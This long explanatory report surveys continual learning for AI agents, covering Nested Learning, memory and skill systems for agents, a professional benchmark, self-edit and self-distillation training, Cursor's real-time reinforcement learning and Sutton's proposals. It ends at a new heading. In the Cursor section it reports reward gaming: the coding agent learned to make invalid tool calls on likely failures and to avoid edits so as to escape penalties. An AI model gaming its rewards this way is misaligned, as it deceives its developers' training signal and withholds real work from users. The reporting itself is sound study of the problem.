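Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, removes the restriction that Di Nepi and colleagues suspected. It describes a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. An ordinary Transformer has only the two extremes, with attention that responds to every new token and weights that never change after release. The researchers took the idea of intermediate speeds partly from the brain, where fast and slow waves accompany different kinds of processing.

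Their model, HOPE, has two main components. The first is a version of Titans in which the parts that produce the keys, the values, the step size and the forgetting rate also change during reading. Each of these parts is a small memory with the update

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ (αₜ I − ηₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; kₜ, v̂ₜ)

In this equation, α is the fraction the memory keeps, η is the step size, and v̂ₜ is a target value the memory generates itself. The term kₜkₜᵀ weakens what the memory already holds under the current key, making room for the new value. In the simplest kind of memory, material stored under a key at a right angle to the current one fades only at the rate set by α. Similar keys can still interfere, as in the experiments with invented place names.

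The second component, the continuum memory system, replaces the feedforward blocks that hold much of a Transformer's knowledge. It is a chain of blocks, each with its own schedule. A block with interval C keeps its weights fixed for C tokens, adds up the changes that those tokens call for, and applies them all at once:

θ_new = θ_old − Σ ηₜ ∇L(θ; xₜ), summed over the last C tokens

If three blocks had intervals of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, a session of 100,000 tokens would change the first block 200 times, the second 20 times and the third twice. When a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it. The fast block can also recover the knowledge, because training links the blocks' starting weights. But the slow blocks have limited capacity too. Behrouz and colleagues call forgetting a natural consequence of compression and write that HOPE has not "solved" it in general.

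They trained two versions of HOPE from scratch, one with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the same eight tests as before. The last column comes from a separate set of models, which had to find a long random code in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Model | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | Finding the code |
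|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% | 40.8% |
| Titans, without attention | 51.7% | 56.8% | 21.2% |
| HOPE | 52.3% | 58.0% | 24.8% |

HOPE's 0.6-point lead over Titans at the smaller size is too small to rely on. The Transformer of that size scored 1.5 points higher here than in the Titans paper, after training on a somewhat different mix of text. HOPE's lead of almost five points over the Transformer at the larger size is more convincing. But HOPE was much worse than the Transformer at recalling an exact detail, and agents often need to do this, for example with an account number or the precise wording of a rule. A variant that keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feedforward blocks scored 42.4% on the code, about the same as the Transformer.

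BABILong tests whether a model can answer questions by combining facts scattered through very long documents. HOPE still did well at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. However, the researchers had fine-tuned HOPE for this test, and they note that small models can do much worse without fine-tuning.

The experiments most relevant to continual learning used bigger models. The researchers gave the feedforward blocks in the three- and eight-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 different update speeds, then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. A company could likewise start from a model it already has, which would lower the cost of trying the method. In one set of tests, the models had to sort short texts into categories that arrived in stages, including 77 kinds of question that bank customers ask. The modified models beat unmodified models that had received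 the same extra training and relied on in-context learning, as well as elastic weight consolidation and a method that adds a separate learning system.

In another experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, into English. When the original model learned one language after the other, its performance fell almost to where it had been without any lessons. Adding levels that update at different speeds steadily reduced this loss, and with three extra levels the model did almost as well as the original had on each language separately. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the design reduces forgetting, but the experiment covered only two languages, and a worker has to learn far more than that in a year.

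### Whether forgetting less is enough

Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning "was already around" and that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He has a point about its history, since Behrouz and colleagues trace networks with fast-changing weights back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1987 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. But "a little bit less" seems to understate the translation result, where the model recovered most of what it would otherwise have lost. An old idea can also become useful once someone makes it work in a language model, as happened when researchers used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models.

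Liu's other objections are harder to answer. In the experiments, people chose the data and tidied it for the model, but he thinks a real learner would have to find its own lessons in whatever happens to it. A system with several parts learning at once also becomes hard to control, because nobody knows which part caused a mistake. If an agent started leaving refunds out of the commission figures, an engineer would have to search several sets of changing weights for the cause, whereas with stored notes the engineer could just read them.

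Transformer adds that the tests measured how well HOPE avoids forgetting, and that none showed whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. The translation experiment is a partial exception, since translating an unfamiliar language is a skill. But the model learned it from prepared materials and didn't have to notice its own mistakes or work out what a customer wanted.

Chris Paxton, a robotics and AI researcher, compared HOPE's 760 million to 1.3 billion weights with the estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and said HOPE still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". His figures leave out the adapted Llama models, but even those, with up to eight billion weights, are less than a hundredth of Gemini's estimated size. The largest HOPE model that Google trained from scratch also learned from 150 times less text than Llama 3.

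HOPE's advantage over the Transformer grew from about two points to almost five between the two small sizes tested. It might keep growing in larger models, or it might shrink once an ordinary Transformer has enough text and computation to learn the same things. Two sizes are too few to tell, and the larger model also trained on more than three times as much text.

An investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of both papers, how far his results went towards continual learning. Behrouz said what he had explained might be enough, "but I doubt that". He had good reason to promote the work, so his doubt counts for more than an outsider's would. The Nested Learning paper similarly describes itself as a roadmap and says that progress will come from making better use of multiple levels.

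### From eight billion weights to a product

Even a version that worked well at full size would be expensive to offer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay generally optimistic about both designs, explains that companies keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. If the weights change for each user, the company loses much of that saving. Titans changes only its memory network, but almost all of HOPE's weights can change during a session. At 16 bits per weight, storing each customer's version of an eight-billion-weight model could take up to 16 gigabytes.

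The essay expects the first uses to avoid this cost, for example by updating a model on recent news once and sharing the result with everyone. It also imagines large firms paying for a version that keeps learning from their code, documents and internal messages. A firm might accept 16 gigabytes of storage for something that saved part of an engineer's salary. The essay reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models, but its author hadn't found anyone applying the design with more computation than the original experiments used.

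Safety testing is another obstacle. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that if a model continues learning after release, the tests its developer ran beforehand may no longer be valid. The developer would have to retest the model as it changed, or limit what the changes could affect.

Nested Learning's vocabulary has spread more easily than its method. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with a "continuum memory system" made up of two caches that store earlier prompts and responses. Updating this memory doesn't change the model's weights. On a set of 310 prompts, the system found a usable stored response 47.7% of the time. Reusing responses can save computation, but it isn't the weight learning that made Nested Learning interesting. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a memory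 based on nested learning when its product only stores text.

In the year or so between the two Google papers, the largest model in the published experiments grew about tenfold, from 760 million weights to eight billion. At the same rate, the method would reach a trillion weights about two years later, around the beginning of 2028. This estimate is very crude, because it rests on two data points and because a company that believed in the method could try it on its largest model at once. But for a 2026 forecast to come true, the companies would have to move much faster than the published work had, or to have started already.

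The results gave good reason to expect serious attempts at weight learning in 2026, and perhaps an early product of the kind Patel predicted, but little reason to expect an agent that learns a job like an employee. To support that forecast, a trial would have to show an agent working in one job for weeks, starting each day with an empty context window, and making fewer mistakes because its weights had changed. Google's papers contain no such trial. Anthropic may have run one privately, but Douglas doesn't mention one in the prediction Transformer quotes.

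## 2026: agents that learn through notes, skills and long context

Google's designs store what a model reads in its weights. Lambert predicted in 2025 that agents could get the same results without changing their weights, given more context, more computation and better tools. In 2026 several research groups tested agents that learn only through written notes and skills. The agents usually got better at work they had practised, but their notes also caused mistakes in other work.

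### Why notes might be enough

An agent finishing a long task may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context window, most of them useless the next day. Before the session ends, it can write a few short notes for every later session to load, such as a rule about refunded orders. It can also save longer documentation for later sessions to search. People who think this is enough for continual learning see no need for a breakthrough, because all the parts already exist.

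An agent need not run out of room for its notes. Suppose it has a context window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it adds 200 tokens of notes for each of ten tasks a day, the other half will fill up in 250 working days. By then its developer will probably have released a better model, which can shorten the old notes and continue from there. The notes only have to cover what is specific to one employer, since general ability improves with each new model.

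Many notes are poor, perhaps because writing a good one requires the agent to work out which things it knows only from today's session. "Fixed the refunds as requested" is useless to a reader who never saw the report. Before release, developers could train models to write better notes. A model would finish a task and write notes for fresh copies of itself, which would then attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. Training would reward the model for how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The model would learn from the unrelated tasks when to ignore a note.

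The argument assumes that an agent can put what it needs to learn into words, find the text at the right moment, and follow it, but each step can fail.

Leading products such as Claude Code already include the basic parts of this approach. *Continual Learning Exam* cites OpenAI's documentation as of October 2026, which describes memories that carry useful context between chats in ChatGPT and Codex, and skills that give both products new capabilities. The paper ranks continual learning in five tiers and places Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the lowest, where fixed rules determine what an agent stores and when. It also reports early signs of the second tier, where the agent makes those decisions itself. An agent on the third tier could adapt how it learns to an unfamiliar field without people giving it a new procedure.

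### From a correction to a rule

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) published every prompt their agent uses to learn from a correction. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Their agent served bank customers, but the same steps would work for a sales report.

Suppose the assistant counts refunded orders as sales. It cannot save a lesson during the conversation, because it might save a confident mistake. Once the task is over, the system reports the failure and gives the assistant the correct sequence of actions and a list of where its own actions differed. The assistant then writes a rule with a condition and an action, such as "When a user asks for a regional sales report, leave out refunded orders." It also writes a question it might have in a future session, such as "Do refunds count as sales?", which the system will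 use to find the rule. If the rule omits a decisive detail from the correction, the system rejects it and lists what is missing.

If the assistant learns only that it failed, it may not guess at the right answer and can save only a warning against repeating what it did.

On Tuesday, the assistant has to search its memory to see the rule. A reminder at the start of the conversation prompts it to search, but the system never inserts the rule automatically. After the task, the assistant rates each rule it retrieved, and the ratings affect how prominently those rules appear in later searches. Spark also merges duplicates, removes notes that are no longer useful, and combines related notes into more general ones. A skill goes further than a note by setting out a whole procedure, such as how to prepare the monthly report.

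Suppose the finance department then asks for a similar report that does include refunds. Two separate rules would conflict whenever someone asked for a sales report, so the assistant may combine them into one rule with two branches, provided that each branch depends on something the assistant can observe, such as which department is asking.

### Four attempts at the same banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested the system on 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes to a database. It went through all 97 tasks four times. The version without memory could search the same documents but kept nothing between attempts. The table shows how many of the 97 tasks each version solved.

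| Model and what it learned from | First attempt | Fourth attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 26 | 48 | 62 |

Sonnet 5 solved twice as many tasks on its fourth attempt with memory as without it. Neither its weights nor those of Mistral Large changed, so this is good evidence that an agent can learn from corrections through text alone. Mistral Large also improved, though less, when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

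Sonnet 5 still failed 35 tasks on all four attempts, although it received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and had to write a rule from it. Mistral Large failed 65 tasks in the same way. When Mistral Large solved a task after corrections, it solved the task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The version without memory repeated its successes 61% of the time, because some tasks were easy for it. A written rule therefore didn't guarantee the right action, even in a test where every correction was accurate. Tablan and colleagues also cite an easier version of this benchmark that puts the crucial policy documents in the prompt. The best models still solved only about 40% of the tasks in that version.

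The gains also depended on meeting the same task again. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, but first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one helped little with another. The simulated customer varied what they said, so the agent couldn't just replay an old conversation. The test shows the agent getting better at recurring situations. It can't show whether the agent would handle a new one better, as an experienced employee would, and each version ran only once.

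In a second experiment, each model read the notes the other had written. Mistral Large averaged 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 23.7% on its fourth attempt with its own. Sonnet 5 averaged 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes, compared with 49.5% on its fourth attempt with its own. Both models had written their notes from the same kind of corrections, so the results suggest that stronger models write better notes, as expected by those who think notes will improve with each release. A company could also keep its notes when it switched to another supplier's model.

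### When one lesson spoils another

An office agent has to learn several kinds of work without letting one disrupt another. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, without announcing the change. The tasks involved querying databases, using software on a customer's behalf, and running simulated science experiments. The agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights and were told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

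The researchers compared three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank saves a lesson after each task and later retrieves the lesson whose original request looks most like the new request. GEPA rewrites a shared set of instructions that the agent reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, notes, skills and controlling code, but keeps a change only if it improves results on the current work. The table gives average changes in percentage points from a starting accuracy of 62%.

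| Method | Gain just after practising a task | Loss from practising other tasks | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods improved the agents slightly on average. GEPA learned the most but also lost the most. Some of the losses affected work the agent hadn't yet practised. After learning to explore a database before answering, the GEPA agent began looking things up when it should have asked a customer for missing information. Its accuracy on those customer requests fell to 6.8 points below its starting level.

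The clearest case of forgetting involved two sets of almost identical requests. In the first, customers left out necessary details, and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, they supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. Before training, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of the cases that required it. Practising the first set with GEPA raised this to 29.8% and improved accuracy by 15.5 points. After the agent practised the second set, it asked in only 11.2% of those cases, and the accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points.

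The two lessons are compatible, since the rule "ask if something is missing, and otherwise go ahead" would have worked for both. Instead of writing that rule, the agent replaced one habit with its opposite. Its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, which gave it little help in telling the two cases apart. An employer could explain the difference, and Spark's branching rules can express this kind of distinction.

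ReasoningBank kept both lessons but often retrieved the wrong one. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the other set for 52% of the requests with missing details. Software compares requests by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. The closest match from the other set scored about 0.84 out of 1, the same as the closest match from within the set, so raising the required score couldn't separate them. Similarity causes trouble in a searchable collection of notes, as it did when real and invented city names interfered in a model's weights, but the notes still contain the original lesson.

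Similar sales reports from two companies could cause the same confusion over refunds. A real agent would also receive its tasks mixed together instead of in blocks of 50. When Chen and colleagues mixed four kinds of task, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the lessons kept competing for space in the same instructions.

### Using a rule only where it belongs

One remedy is to limit each lesson to the kind of work it came from. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine kinds of programming error. The agent wrote a short skill for each kind, and a set of tests determined whether the skill was kept. In one experiment, the researchers changed only where the agent used a skill for errors at the boundaries of a range.

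| Use of the same skill | Average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.775 |
| On every task | 0.713 |
| On boundary errors only | 0.816 |

The skill raised the score on boundary errors by about 0.4 but lowered it by even more on programs that handled missing values. An agent that applied the skill everywhere would have done better without it. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues and shows that much of the damage comes from applying a good lesson to the wrong tasks.

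The researchers gave the agent in this experiment an advantage by labelling each task. In longer trials, agents with labels averaged 0.848, while those that had to work out the kind of error themselves averaged 0.810, not far above the 0.793 of an agent with no skills. In a separate test, fetching the wrong skill lowered the score from 0.764 to 0.686, while fetching the right one raised it to 0.862. An office agent can sometimes use a reliable label, such as the client's name or the type of report, but many requests have none.

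The agents also rarely improved their existing skills. Across 27 trials they added 63 skills, but the 17 times they returned to a kind of error that a skill already covered, none of their proposed revisions passed the tests. A less strict test accepted more changes and gave better results overall, though some of those changes did harm. With a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the skills brought no clear gain because the model already scored 0.909 without them.

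Another remedy is to retest the agent on tasks it has already solved before accepting a new note. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, had their agent keep examples of solved tasks. Whenever the agent proposed a change to its notes, skills or instructions, the system reran these examples and rejected the change if any failed. They tested this on household tasks in a text-based simulation, using Qwen3.5-9B with fixed weights.

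Without learning, the agent succeeded on 47.1% of the tasks. When it accepted changes without regard to old examples, it reached 63.0%, but its success on earlier kinds of tasks fell by an average of 10.9 points from its best level on each. With the check, it reached 61.7%, and the average drop was 2.6 points. That is a good trade, although the check may not be the only way to get it. The paper's table shows that a memory system called MemRL reached 60.7% with an average drop of 1.8 points, although the paper's text gives 55.6% as the best result from a competing method.

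The check also needs old tasks with answers that a computer can verify. A company could keep last month's sales reports and rerun them after every change to the notes. This would be much harder for work such as choosing podcast clips, where someone would have to judge each new selection.

### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles, including accountant, engineer and lawyer. Each task consists of five assignments, and the agent must pass each one to receive the next. The agent works with real files and simulated versions of programs such as email, Slack and GitHub. It keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next, but its weights never change.

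One task puts the agent in charge of checking a processor design called Ibex for a company that uses an old version of it.

1. The agent compares the old version with the newest one and works out which of the later bug fixes affect the company's chip.
2. A colleague asks whether the chip's count of completed instructions can be trusted. The agent runs tests on a simulation and uses its list of fixes to explain each error.
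3. The company decides to keep the old design and add the fixes to it. One of them needs a signal that the old design lacks, which the agent should have noticed in the first assignment, so it has to adapt the fix and repeat the earlier tests.
4. A security specialist wants to know which security fixes matter. The agent has to test them without breaking its earlier repairs.
5. Customers need a list of known faults in two chips already on sale. One chip uses an even older design, so the agent reruns its tests on that one and corrects a draft wherever the results disagree with it.

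The checklist for each assignment grows from 25 items to 36, and the agent must satisfy every item to pass. Anyone doing this job would learn a lot that helps with later assignments, but much of what carries over is in files that stay in the agent's workspace, such as the list of fixes from the first assignment. An agent with no memory could open that list and continue. In 88 of the 120 tasks, a later assignment or its checklist refers to files from an earlier one.

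The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two separate runs. In one run, the agent could submit each assignment only once. In the other, an agent that failed was told which part of the checklist it had failed, without seeing the individual items, and could revise its work once. The table shows, for each assignment, the share of the 120 tasks in which an agent had passed that assignment and all earlier ones.

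| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All 600 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5, one submission | 79.2% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, one revision | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5, one revision | 74.2% | 48.3% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 19.2% | 40.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol, one revision | 65.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 17.5% | 33.2% |

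The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23.3%. Feedback and a revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 combinations, and 13.2 points for Sonnet 5. A second try would help even an agent that learned nothing from the first, so these gains don't measure learning alone.

The scores understate how well the agents did on individual assignments, because every assignment an agent never reached counts as a failure. With one revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted, about three in four. The checklists are also strict. They average about 27 items, so an agent that got each item right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get every item right on about 76% of its assignments.

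At that level, grading mistakes matter too. Another AI agent marked the work, and in a sample of 60 submissions it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items and disagreed on 23. One wrongly failed item ends the task for an agent with no revisions left. These disagreements would affect the final score much less if most of them fell in submissions that had other faults.

The exam did not compare agents with and without their accumulated notes, although the paper describes a way to do this, which is to empty the agent's memory before each task and keep everything else the same. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the notes helped. The agents may have learned well but faced very hard assignments, or their notes from one profession may have interfered with work in the next, as happened in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The score of 47.7% is therefore weak evidence that learning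 from stored text has failed.

The choice of harness also made a large difference. With one revision allowed, six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The models' weights were the same in both, so the difference had to come from something else, such as how each harness handled memory, tools and long tasks. Hermes-Agent also used almost twice as many tokens. A company might gain as much from a better harness as from waiting for the next model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

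Newer models did not always do better. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of assignments with one revision, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7%. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents will learn better from notes with every release, because it covers only three versions of one model family and a three-point difference between single runs could be chance.

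### Summaries, taste and rules that change

Patel complained in 2025 that Claude Code's summaries left out the reasons for hard-won improvements, so Claude Code later undid them. Chen and colleagues observed a similar problem. GEPA had built up seven sections of advice on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, but condensed them into one section of 1,034 characters when the agent moved on to customer requests. A 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it.

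The objection still holds when an agent repeatedly rewrites one summary, but it is weaker when the agent keeps separate notes and leaves the old ones intact. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GEPA happened to add new sections without shortening the old ones, and the agent lost none of its earlier gains. But the right note becomes harder to find as the collection grows. ReasoningBank was already confusing similar requests after a hundred tasks, which an agent doing ten a day would complete in ten days.

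Patel also doubted that notes could teach a skill people can't fully describe, such as playing the saxophone. These experiments don't settle that question, because their results could be marked right or wrong. One test checked whether a bank's database was correct, and the professionals who wrote the Continual Learning Exam had to give every checklist item a clear pass or fail. An agent might learn from notes which podcast clips a particular editor would choose, but none of these tests required that kind of taste. At present, stored text works best for explicit rules that come up often, apply to work the agent can recognise, and have results someone can check, as is true of a good deal of office work.

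Even explicit rules can change, and protecting a rule makes it harder to update. In Tablan and colleagues' system, the agent may not contradict or weaken a verified rule because of its own later experience. It can combine two verified rules into branches, but otherwise it can only save a separate note about the conflict. This makes sense in a test where the right answers never change. But if the company started counting refunds as sales next year, the old rule would still be labeled "verified", and the agent would still be instructed to follow it. Someone at the company would have to tell the agent about the new policy, as they would tell an employee, and also make sure the old rule was removed from its notes and skills.

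## 2026: updating a model's weights from its work, and the obstacles in production

An agent that stored its lessons in its weights wouldn't have to search its notes for them. But in the experiments with invented facts, a model that learned twenty facts in a row correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about them afterward. Researchers have tried to improve on this result by changing what a model trains on and how it trains. At least one company already updates the weights of a commercial agent several times a day.

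### Models that write their own training data

Experiments have shown that a model learns a fact better from varied examples than from one repeated sentence, but a much stronger model wrote those examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own examples, using a method called SEAL that has two loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and lists what follows from it. Given a refund policy, for instance, it might write that commissions should leave out refunded orders too. It then trains an adapter on the passage and the list, and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write lists that lead to good answers. It minimises

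L(θ) = −E[r(SE, τ, θ)]

SE is a self-edit, the paper's term for the text the model writes. τ is the set of questions, r is the reward for answering them well after the update, and E is the average over passages and self-edits. In practice, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained on every list three times, kept the list that gave the best answers for each passage, and fine-tuned the model on those 50 lists. They did this twice, using the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

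| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Karpathy worried that a model's own thoughts about a text vary too little to be useful for training. Here a small model learned at least as well from its own text as from a far stronger model's, once it had practised writing such text. The practice required prepared questions with known answers, but the model could then write lists for new passages without them.

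The gains are still modest, because the model understood these passages well when it could read them but answered only 47% of the questions correctly afterwards. Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on eight passages one after another, with nothing to prevent forgetting. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse.

### Learning to do without the example

Self-distillation appeared earlier as a way to protect old knowledge. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a model new material. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student's context window contains only the task, while the teacher's also contains an expert's worked example.

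The student first writes its own answer. The teacher then goes through that answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

Here x is the task, c is the worked example, π stands for the model's probabilities, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student has reached the point in a sales report where it must say whether refunded orders are "included" or "excluded". It gives these words 80% and 20%, while the teacher, which has seen a correct report, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is

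0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

If training moves the student to 15% and 85%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with this formula but got their best results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the expert's exact words, which may be unlike anything the model would write. Self-distillation is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it produced itself, so it needs to change less. On a test of choosing software tools, the teacher, which is the same model shown examples, got every answer right, compared with 42% without the examples. The teacher's probabilities differed from the original model's by only about half as much as those of a model fine-tuned on the examples.

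The researchers also used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. It got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model with the right article in its prompt scored 91% and 100%, only two points higher on each measure. When a model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost each skill as soon as it began learning the next.

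O'Neill and colleagues had much less success with a similar method on their twenty facts. Three skills with large sets of examples are easier to keep apart than twenty single facts. Model size may also matter, because the teacher is only as good as the model's in-context learning. For a model with three billion weights, self-distillation did worse on science questions than ordinary fine-tuning, but it did better by four points at seven billion and by seven points at 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues ran their sequence on a model with four billion weights.

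The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student sometimes copied the teacher by beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

A version of the technique is already in commercial use. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding agent. When the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder listing the available tools and used the model's new probabilities as the teacher for that one step. This feedback is more precise than a single score for hundreds of actions, one of Karpathy's complaints about reinforcement learning. But Cursor did this before it released the model.

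### A coding agent that changes every five hours

Cursor also trains its models on how people use them after release. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions of Tab throughout the day and trained them on which suggestions users accepted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company extended this approach to its agent, Composer.

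Cursor's editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A full cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update, which keeps the training on-policy.

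In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced them. The gains are small, but they come from a deployed agent that in 2026 was updating its weights from real work every few hours, in a product people pay for.

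The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so the agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behavior is easier to catch in a live product than in a simulation because real users complain, though this applies only to faults users can see.

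All of Composer's customers use the same weights, so whatever it learns this way has to suit all of them. It can learn a better way of editing Python, but not a refund rule that differs between two companies. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Cursor also gets feedback within about an hour of most edits, and expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks.

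### Sutton's cure for forgetting

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, finds the phrase "continual learning" redundant. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, he says all learning is continual and a model with frozen weights is the oddity. He argues that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. A learner can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

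Javed, his former student and current business partner, counts Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning but calls the method inefficient. Cursor needs large batches of examples from many users, because an update from one example would damage what the model already knows. Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and recommends two changes. Each weight should have its own step size, which the network learns from experience, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network should also keep generating new units at random and retain those that prove useful.

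The two-weight model from the first section shows why he needs both. It starts at w = (1,1), outputs 2 for the input (1,1), and has to learn to output 3 for (1,0). Only the first weight receives input from (1,0), and changing it enough to learn the new output spoils the old one. Suppose the network happens to generate a new unit that computes x₁ − x₂, which is 0 for the old input and 1 for the new one. If this unit's weight can move quickly while the others stay almost still, training sets it to 2. The model then outputs 1 + 2 = 3 for the new input and still outputs 2 for the old one. A random unit will rarely fit this well, so a large network would have to try a great many.

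New units also address a different problem, loss of plasticity, which is a network's declining ability to learn anything new. Many networks use units of the form

h = max(0, w·x + b)

If training pushes b so low that w·x + b is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so ordinary training never changes them again. A network that has learned many tasks one after another can accumulate such units, along with others that have become too alike. Sutton describes this as using up the variety that the random starting weights provided.

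Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature* about two years before the interview, modifies ordinary training by continually introducing units with new random weights. In their experiments, standard networks got worse at learning new tasks over a long series, while networks trained with the new method kept learning. This is good evidence that the method can remedy loss of plasticity in networks much smaller than a language model. It doesn't show that forgetting can be remedied, since a network can keep learning new tasks while losing old ones. An agent whose developer replaces its base model every few months may also never run long enough to lose its plasticity.

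Javed doesn't think developers can apply these algorithms to an existing language model. The network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so a company would have to train a new model from scratch. He expects the results to be worse at first, and says the big companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, another AI company, to found Oak Lab. They hope to run a mind with a trillion weights on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current hardware but could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton presented the design they want to build at NeurIPS, in *The Oak Architecture: A Vision of SuperIntelligence from Experience*. Oak Lab appears not to have published any results yet. The evidence for its programme is the founders' earlier research,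 none of which shows a large model learning a job.

### A million separate sets of weights

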